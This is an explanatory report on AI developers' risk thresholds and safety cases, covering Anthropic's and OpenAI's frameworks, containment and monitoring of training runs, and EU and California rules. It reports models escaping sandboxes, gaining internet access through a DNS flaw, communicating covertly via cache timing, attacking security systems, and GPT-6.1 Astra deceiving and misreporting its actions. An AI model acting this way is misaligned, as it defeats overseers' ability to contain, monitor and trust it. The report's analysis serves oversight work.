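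The argument goes through the ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. For each one, Anthropic considers what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and how far monitoring and restrictions limit it. Anthropic then rates the overall risk. When it released Fable 5 to the public, for example, it had to consider two more routes, through other AI developers and through governments, but still rated the risk as very low.

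The argument for a new model is often a comparison with one already assessed. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low because the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying behaviour. Any error in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one.

METR has disputed one of Anthropic's arguments, which concerned automated research rather than misalignment or weapons. The February 2026 Risk Report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and raised significant issues with the rigour of the analysis. In June, however, METR's tests of Mythos 5 were consistent with Anthropic's judgement that the model was below the threshold for automated research.

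On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report that raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. According to a news report carried by the brokerage Webull, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the more cautious rating.

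Opus 5 received the old rating in July, and Opus 5.5 received the new one in September. The rating changed mainly because Anthropic was less confident in its own arguments, not because tests found Opus 5.5 more dangerous. Uncertainty had also led Anthropic to a more cautious decision on Opus 4. That decision activated specific protections, whereas Anthropic's policy does not define "low" or "very low" or name a rating at which the company must stop.

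### When a developer can revise its own threshold

*RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes how Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. The threshold used to focus on whether a model could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but now focuses on whether it can replace a world-leading specialist.

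This change may have decided the result. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success, which sounds very much like the assistance the old wording described. Outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic changed the threshold because of Mythos 5, though the timing doesn't prove it.

Anthropic called the change a clarification and said the new wording better tracks the threat that concerns it. There is a good argument for the change, because almost any useful research tool helps experts to some degree, so a threshold for "assisting" them is a poor measure of danger unless it specifies how much help is too much. Replacing a scarce specialist removes an obstacle that now stops most groups. But the new threshold is higher, and a model could make a catastrophe considerably more likely without reaching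 it.

Anthropic has previously revised its rules close to a release. In May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It argued that many people were more likely to gain access to an unprotected model through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees would be able to steal one. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. It has also changed its definition of automated AI research twice since February 2026, most recently in version 3.4, which did not change the weapons thresholds. Each explanation is plausible, but a company that profits from releasing models will notice overly strict rules more easily than lax ones.

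Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes old versions and a list of changes. About once a year, an outside reviewer assesses whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Anthropic still sets the thresholds for its own models, whereas ONR does not run the plants to which its risk targets apply.

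Anthropic could have reduced the doubt about Mythos 5 by testing the model against both wordings and publishing both results. If Mythos 5 had crossed the old threshold but not the new one, readers could have judged whether the revision was justified. Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate, ideally through national regulation.

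## OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold and its safety cases for training

Anthropic no longer promises to pause when a model crosses a weapons threshold, but OpenAI still has a similar rule. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level. In the summer of 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. That September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that cover training runs, before any decision about release.

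### What High and Critical require

The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger with no precedent. For cyberattacks, the levels are:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful software flaws | Exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
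| Danger | Many more attacks of existing kinds | One actor could cause a catastrophe, for example by hacking military or industrial systems |
| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against misaligned actions before large-scale internal use | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |

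OpenAI's High and Critical cyber thresholds differ mostly in degree. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains that a High model might develop working remote attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems. A Critical model can do this by itself in "many" such systems, but the framework doesn't specify how many.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also objects that High depends on automation, even though a model could make human attackers far more dangerous before it can automate their work. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues has the opposite gap, because it leaves out autonomous attacks.

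OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports.

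### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The announcement did not include any scores.

During a test in July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attention was therefore already shifting from the dangers of releasing models to those of training and testing them. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model high scores on the tasks it attempts.

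| Date | Evidence | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | A few days of internal tests, expert assessments | Critical not ruled out | Pause Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security controls, and monitor all use of Astra as an agent |
| 18 August | The same evidence, still preliminary | Astra may meet Critical | Keep the largest planned RL run on hold, after a two-week pause of RL on models meant for release |
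| 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | No new finding announced | Restart the large RL run |
| 1 September | Further benchmarks and expert-led attacks | Astra meets Critical | Release with safeguards, and limit access to the strongest cyber abilities |

OpenAI's framework prescribes a halt for a Critical model, but OpenAI responded less strictly to the finding that Critical capability could not be ruled out. Some Astra training and testing continued under the new controls, while many other jobs waited until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

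The evidence of 1 September was much stronger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The score was weak evidence about unknown flaws, and OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

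Experts also directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped from the browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web page. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results closely match the wording of the Critical threshold except for "many", because the published examples involve only a few systems. Irregular's finding that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets is also evidence against Critical. Someone else could have judged the same evidence to fall at the top of High. But as with Anthropic's decision on Opus 4, wrongly assuming the higher level was a less serious mistake than wrongly assuming the lower one.

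OpenAI restarted the large RL run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. This does not necessarily violate the halt rule, which applies only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI said it had put new requirements in place before restarting. However, OpenAI both writes the Critical standard and judges whether the company has met it.

### The argument for releasing Astra

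OpenAI could no longer make an inability argument about Astra, so it argued that safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". These safeguards have to cover both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model.

Against misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight attempts worked would be

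1 − 0.915<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.51

Refusals are the first layer of safeguards. OpenAI also uses classifiers to check for misuse and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. It initially offered Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, even when it has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

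To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models very difficult or impossible hacking exercises and made it tempting to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But when the framework came out, AI Lab Watch had objected that such tests can't provide strong evidence against scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. A scheming model might take catastrophic actions so rarely that testers would be unlikely to see one.

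Like the top claim of the cyber template, OpenAI's claim lacks a number. The framework defines how bad a severe harm is, but "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify how improbable that harm has to be.

### Safety cases for training runs

A model with Critical cyber abilities may be dangerous before release because it could attack the systems used to train it. On 20 September 2026, a research model got out of its training environment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the model gained limited internet access by exploiting a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

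During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published its guidelines for training safety cases. It wants structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and the framework that would make these practices binding was still unfinished. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only RL training, not later use of the model.

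The documentation should support claims about alignment, containment and monitoring. The last column of the table gives examples of defeaters:

| Claim | What the developer should do | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: training doesn't teach the model to misbehave | Remove tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests | The model behaves well only when it recognises a test |
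| Containment: the model can't leave its environment | Have recent versions of the model attack the sandbox (the isolated environment) and every service it can reach | A gap like the DNS mistake |
| Monitoring: staff notice and stop harmful actions | Build monitors that catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and pause the run if nobody answers an urgent alert | The monitors miss an attack that red-teamers have planted |

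The guidelines also keep the automated graders that score a model's work from seeing its step-by-step reasoning. A model that lost points for suspicious reasoning might learn to hide that reasoning, which would make the monitors that read it less useful.

The three claims protect against each other's failures, because a model has to misbehave, escape and go unnoticed before it can do harm undisturbed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tries to escape in 1 of 1,000 tasks, the sandbox fails in 1 of 100 attempts, and the monitors miss 1 of 10 escapes. In a training run with a million tasks, the expected number of unnoticed escapes is

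1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1

Suppose the model becomes so good at hacking that the sandbox fails half the time and the monitors miss half of the escapes. The expected number of undetected escapes rises to 250, even though the model tries to escape no more often. The Preparedness Framework warns that, even at the High threshold, a model that can get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to control every other risk.

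### Dissent reports and vetoes

Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI wants to review these safety cases. Someone outside the team that wrote the case looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. This directly counters confirmation bias, provided that the dissenter has enough time and access to find flaws.

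The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is also held accountable for the safety case in performance reviews. This should encourage care, though it could also make a leader reluctant to report a problem that would count against them.

Auditors should have enough access to check whether the case is valid, and internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee should be able to read it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, notes that this committee has a duty only to OpenAI's mission and supposedly has the power to halt releases. The senior leaders with vetoes lack this independence from the company's commercial interests.

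The team also needs a plan to pause every affected run as soon as a new finding invalidates the safety case. The finding may come from a different run, since a flaw in a shared sandbox undermines the containment claim for every model that trains in it. After a serious misalignment incident, OpenAI wants researchers to look for the cause by repeating parts of the training with changes, and the company should then publish the conclusions.

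Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. He would extend the vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. He also thinks a model's attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Otherwise, a company with good containment could overlook evidence that its alignment claim is false. He doubts that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

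Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, has a more basic objection: OpenAI assumes that RL must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks it should train only if it can guarantee that its models won't interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz replies that some expected damage is acceptable if it is limited and OpenAI can pay for it, but not if it could be catastrophic. Neither Bu nor The Indian Express mentions a numerical limit in the guidelines, and without one, the reviewers have to settle this disagreement again for every run.

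### How the evidence changes from research to release

On 18 November, OpenAI explained how its precautions differ between research, internal use and external release:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main support for the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Containment |
| Internal use | The wider internet, Slack, company code and internal systems, if employees give it access | Alignment tests, blocking safeguards and close monitoring |
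| External release | Whatever customers connect it to | Protection against misuse and misalignment at a much larger scale |

A strong containment argument is of little use once employees start using the model, because they deliberately give it access to things the sandbox blocked. Before internal use begins, OpenAI therefore needs better evidence of how the model behaves.

Tests alone may not supply the evidence needed for a release decision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The usual tests had missed these failures, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on them. Internal use thus provides evidence for the release decision, but it exposes employees and company systems to risk.

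OpenAI has also found weaknesses in its containment. It restarted frontier training on 1 October without live internet access and gave its agents an offline collection of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents acting as red-teamers still escaped from the virtual machines (simulated computers) meant to isolate them. Agents also found a way to communicate by changing data in a processor's memory cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws and added checks for models that try to collaborate. A safety case written before these tests would have overstated how well the sandbox isolated the agents.

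Reaction times have also improved. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, or they were supposed to pause the activity. A model could therefore continue for an hour. By November, a system called Control Room could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. This shortens only the last step, after staff have decided to stop the model, but 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training also stops automatically, without a staff decision, if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

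### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was more deceptive, and not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview, considers the decision good news on balance.

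OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra although it crossed a capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons unrelated to crossing one, since Jain described how the model tended to behave. In safety-case terms, OpenAI could not support the claim that the model would reliably behave as intended.

This failure doesn't prove that a release would have exceeded a risk threshold. Closer monitoring might have kept the risk low, and chief executive Sam Altman presented the decision as a normal product choice about a model that would not have been good for users. OpenAI can also try to correct deception with further training, which it hoped to do with the same base model, whereas it can't easily remove Astra's hacking skills without making it a worse programmer.

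### The proposal for successive capability limits

The Critical threshold triggers safeguards but doesn't cap how capable a model may become. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Under their proposal, Business Standard reports, a developer would need safeguards in place before its systems crossed each of a series of thresholds. Altman and Brockman argued that even a well-aligned system could escape human control if people no longer understood its decisions.

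They did not specify the thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base them on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub> to the *n* tokens that actually come next, then

perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>

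A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Unlike the Critical cyber threshold, perplexity doesn't depend on how someone interprets the word "many".

But the number depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall. The first divides it into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 8. The second divides it into 1,500 smaller tokens, so its perplexity is

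8<sup>1,000/1,500</sup> = 4

and it looks twice as good. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. He adds that it misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous without approaching the limit. Perplexity is also a more distant proxy for harm than a hacking test.

For the first limit, OpenAI suggests that developers should have to show that people can still monitor the model. This is close to the monitoring claim in its training safety cases. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve, which is reasonable if someone other than the developer decides when the techniques have improved enough. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

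OpenAI had promised in August to extend the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. On 10 November, the newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page included Control Room and a model for cybersecurity work, but no revised framework. The April 2025 version therefore still seemed to be in force, even though OpenAI had said it needed a broader approach.

### What outsiders can verify

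Outsiders can check some of what OpenAI says about a model's abilities. AISI and Irregular tested Astra themselves, and their results broadly support the view that it is very capable at hacking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) ranked OpenAI first among AI companies for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with various external testers, although Anthropic received the best overall grade.

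Claims about training are harder to check because the evidence is inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine that evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training.

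Apollo's task is the closest to reviewing a safety case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes how a team of six will spend four months examining four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions:

- training did not encourage it;
- strong tests and red-teaming don't provoke it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
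- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may remove confidential information but cannot demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

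Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of Altman's promise in September to treat outside evaluators like employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

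The restrictions matter most for claims that something has not happened, such as that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo can search the records it receives, but an employee who saw something odd might have mentioned it only on Slack.

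## Threshold tests in the EU code of practice and California law

OpenAI chooses which outsiders may examine its training records, but in the European Union a regulator can demand evidence from the developers of the most advanced models. These developers must by law assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. The independent experts who led the drafting included Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the paper on risk thresholds with Koessler and Schuett.

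### The framework and the model report

Under the code, the provider (the company that puts a model on the market) sets rules for all its models in a Safety and Security Framework. It argues that a particular model meets those rules in a Model Report.

The framework has to include:

- the criteria by which the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, with reasons;
- the safeguards it would need at each level of risk;
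- an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far;
- the points during development and use at which it will run quick extra tests;
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks.

The provider must define risk tiers for four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, so they are capability thresholds. The provider may add other measures, such as estimates of harm. There must always be at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

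The provider also has to explain why its tiers keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had done little or nothing to show this.

### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

For each risk, the provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It then compares the model with the tiers, adds a safety margin, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if they all are. If any is unacceptable, or the provider can foresee that one soon will be, it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

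The safety margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty: the model's abilities may grow after the assessment, the tests may have missed some abilities, and the safeguards may fail. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

Suppose a provider sets a cyber tier at a score of 50% on a set of hacking exercises (the numbers here are invented). It allows a margin of 10 points, 6 for better tools and 4 for abilities the tests missed, so it treats any model that scores 40% or more as having reached the tier. A model that scores 43% needs the safeguards for that tier. Another provider that set its tier at 60%, with the same margin, could release the same model without those safeguards.

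Both providers could claim to follow the code. The code sets no common limit, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, would have to judge which provider had the better justification.

### How closely the model report resembles a safety case

The Model Report has all four parts of a safety case, but the code leaves important details to the provider:

| Part | Required in the Model Report | Left to the provider |
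|---|---|---|
| Objective | A conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable | How much risk is acceptable |
| Argument | A detailed justification, including the safety margins | How to structure it and how much confidence is enough |
| Evidence | All relevant test results, at least five random samples from each relevant test, descriptions of safeguards and their limitations, and available external reports | Which tests to use, provided they are state of the art |
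| Scope | The model versions, their expected use, and foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail | How precisely to define those conditions |

The required list of conditions is one of the code's best features, because the provider must write down possible defeaters before they occur. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming had asked for something similar.

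However, a provider could supply everything in the table and still argue poorly. The required contents do not oblige it to break the justification into claims that a reviewer can check one by one, or to include a dissenting assessment like the one in OpenAI's training guidelines. If no independent evaluators took part in testing, the provider has to explain why it was exempt, but reviewing a model's test results is narrower than reviewing the whole argument.

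The provider must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the provider immediately sends an interim version with the justification. The provider doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release, whereas a British nuclear operator needs a licence. The public sees only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

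### When the provider has to update its documents

The code combines fixed dates with event-based triggers, as Buhl and colleagues recommended for safety cases:

| Trigger | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the model in a way that materially undermines the justification | Repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report | Before the change reaches the market |
| Something else undermines it, such as an incident or a better test | The same | Within a "reasonable" time |
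| The model is among the provider's most capable on the market | Update the Model Report | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| The provider confirms an updated Model Report | Give the AI Office access | Within five business days |
| The provider has reason to doubt its framework, or a year has passed | Assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it | Whichever comes first |

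A provider can skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, or if the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month. The second exemption saves work on a report that would soon be out of date, but releases sometimes fall through, as GPT-6.1 Astra's did.

Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

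A model gets lighter treatment if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed the full assessment, and the AI Office must have its report. Models that were already on the market before the code came out can also serve as references, unless there are reasonable grounds to doubt that their risks are acceptable. The provider then has to show three things about the new model:

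- it creates no materially different way for the harm to occur;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences;
- nothing else about it could materially increase the risk.

If this holds for every systemic risk, the provider does not have to make the six-monthly updates or publish summaries of the Model Report. If it holds for a particular risk, the provider also does not have to give outside evaluators free access to monitor that risk after release.

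These comparisons could become less strict over time. If each of ten successive models scores one point higher than its predecessor and the provider calls every difference negligible, the tenth will score ten points above the original reference. A careful provider would compare each new model with both its predecessor and the original reference.

### One update under these rules

Suppose the first provider in the example above released a model in January 2027 that scored 30% on the hacking exercises. In June, it wants to add a tool that lets the model work unattended for hours. A quick test with the tool gives a score of 39%. The old justification was based on a much weaker model, so the provider has to repeat the full assessment before it releases the tool.

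In the full assessment, the testers raise the score to 43%, which counts as reaching the tier. The provider's framework requires identity checks and misuse classifiers at that tier. The provider adds them, finds that they block 90% of harmful requests, and concludes that the risk is acceptable. It states in the updated Model Report that this conclusion will no longer hold if the share of harmful requests blocked falls below 80%.

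The company confirms the report on Monday 14 June and releases the tool the next day. It has until Monday 21 June to give the AI Office access. Customers, including attackers, could therefore use the tool for six days before the AI Office sees why the company considers it safe.

In August, a new jailbreak spreads, and the classifiers now block only 60% of harmful requests. This meets one of the conditions in the report, so the provider must update the report again, though this time the code only requires it to do so within a reasonable time. Meanwhile, the provider should restrict the tool, because the provider may proceed only while the risk is acceptable. If attackers use the model in a serious breach, the provider must report it within five days of learning that the model was involved.

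The version with the tool could not have counted as similarly safe to the January model because it scored 13 points higher. A smaller model with the same safeguards and lower scores on every benchmark might qualify.

### What is binding, and how the Commission has enforced it

The code is voluntary, but the duties in the EU's AI Act are binding. A provider that doesn't sign the code must meet those duties in another way, and signing doesn't conclusively prove compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

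The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. A further regulation came into force on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that this regulation covers how providers must give the Commission access to a model and how proceedings that may lead to a fine should run.

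The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

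On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and investigations as a possible next one, which suggests that no formal investigation was under way at that point, although several news reports call the AI Office's actions an investigation.

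It is also unclear how far the AI Act covers testing. Constantin reports that lawyers think testing falls under the Act's research exemption. A Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. On this view, the regulator could act after an escape but might not be able to demand a convincing containment argument beforehand. The code's commitments, however, cover a model's whole life, including development.

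Virkkunen said the first requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. She did not mention whether the providers' acceptance criteria were strict enough, although the threshold test depends on this.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to disclose how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Large developers must write, implement and publish a safety framework and send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) adds that developers must update the framework every year.

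In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The law allows civil penalties for violations, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* notes.

California's law is binding, unlike the EU code, but it focuses on whether developers disclose and follow their own rules. A developer that openly sets a lax threshold and keeps to it would seem to comply. Under the EU code, the same developer would also have to convince the AI Office that its threshold keeps the risk acceptable. Publishing a lax threshold still has some value, because it lets journalists, researchers and competitors criticise it.

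### How OpenAI answers both sets of rules

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both sets of rules. The document is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the framework that OpenAI wrote under the EU code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

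The new framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. It counts any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dollar figure is at least 100 times lower, yet the upper two of the three cyber tiers are worded much like High and Critical. If High and Critical are appropriate for the larger harms, they may be too lenient for the smaller ones. OpenAI doesn't explain in the published document why the same capability thresholds are appropriate for both, though it may do so in the full version for the AI Office.

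Two other parts of the document fit the code poorly:

- Tier 3 for cyberattacks is the highest, and its description closely matches the Critical threshold, which OpenAI says Astra has met. The code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI now seems to need a fourth.
- OpenAI has not published any tiers for harmful manipulation, although the code requires them. It argues that monitoring after release deals with this risk better than tests before release. That may be right, but it is a reason to change the code rather than to leave out the tiers.

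For its safety margin, OpenAI treats the abilities it finds in a single round of testing as a minimum. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is sensible, but OpenAI doesn't say how strong the evidence must be to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead makes a "holistic judgment", which an outsider would find hard to check.

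OpenAI promises less about updates than the code requires. Every six months, the code requires an updated report unless an exception applies, while OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" its report. OpenAI also considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, whereas the code's exception applies only if the model's tendencies and access to tools are unchanged too. A model that became more deceptive but not more capable would need a new report under the code's six-month rule, but not under OpenAI's. OpenAI does promise a separate update whenever the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, so the difference matters mainly for changes that OpenAI considers minor.

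The framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases. OpenAI's safety cases for training runs therefore go further than the framework. However, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for any material change to the framework within 30 days, which would make it harder to remove a threshold without explanation.

### Should developers or regulators set the limits?

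Developers know their models best, and tests go out of date quickly. If the EU had written a particular hacking test into its rules in 2025, the strongest models might have made it useless within a year. The code's drafters allowed for such changes. According to the legal information service Lexis+, the March 2025 draft dropped key performance indicators and gave providers more freedom in how to achieve the code's aims.

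The AI Act shows how a fixed threshold can become outdated. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting said they had written the chapter's rules for about 5 to 15 providers. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, including many that are no longer among the most advanced. They recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

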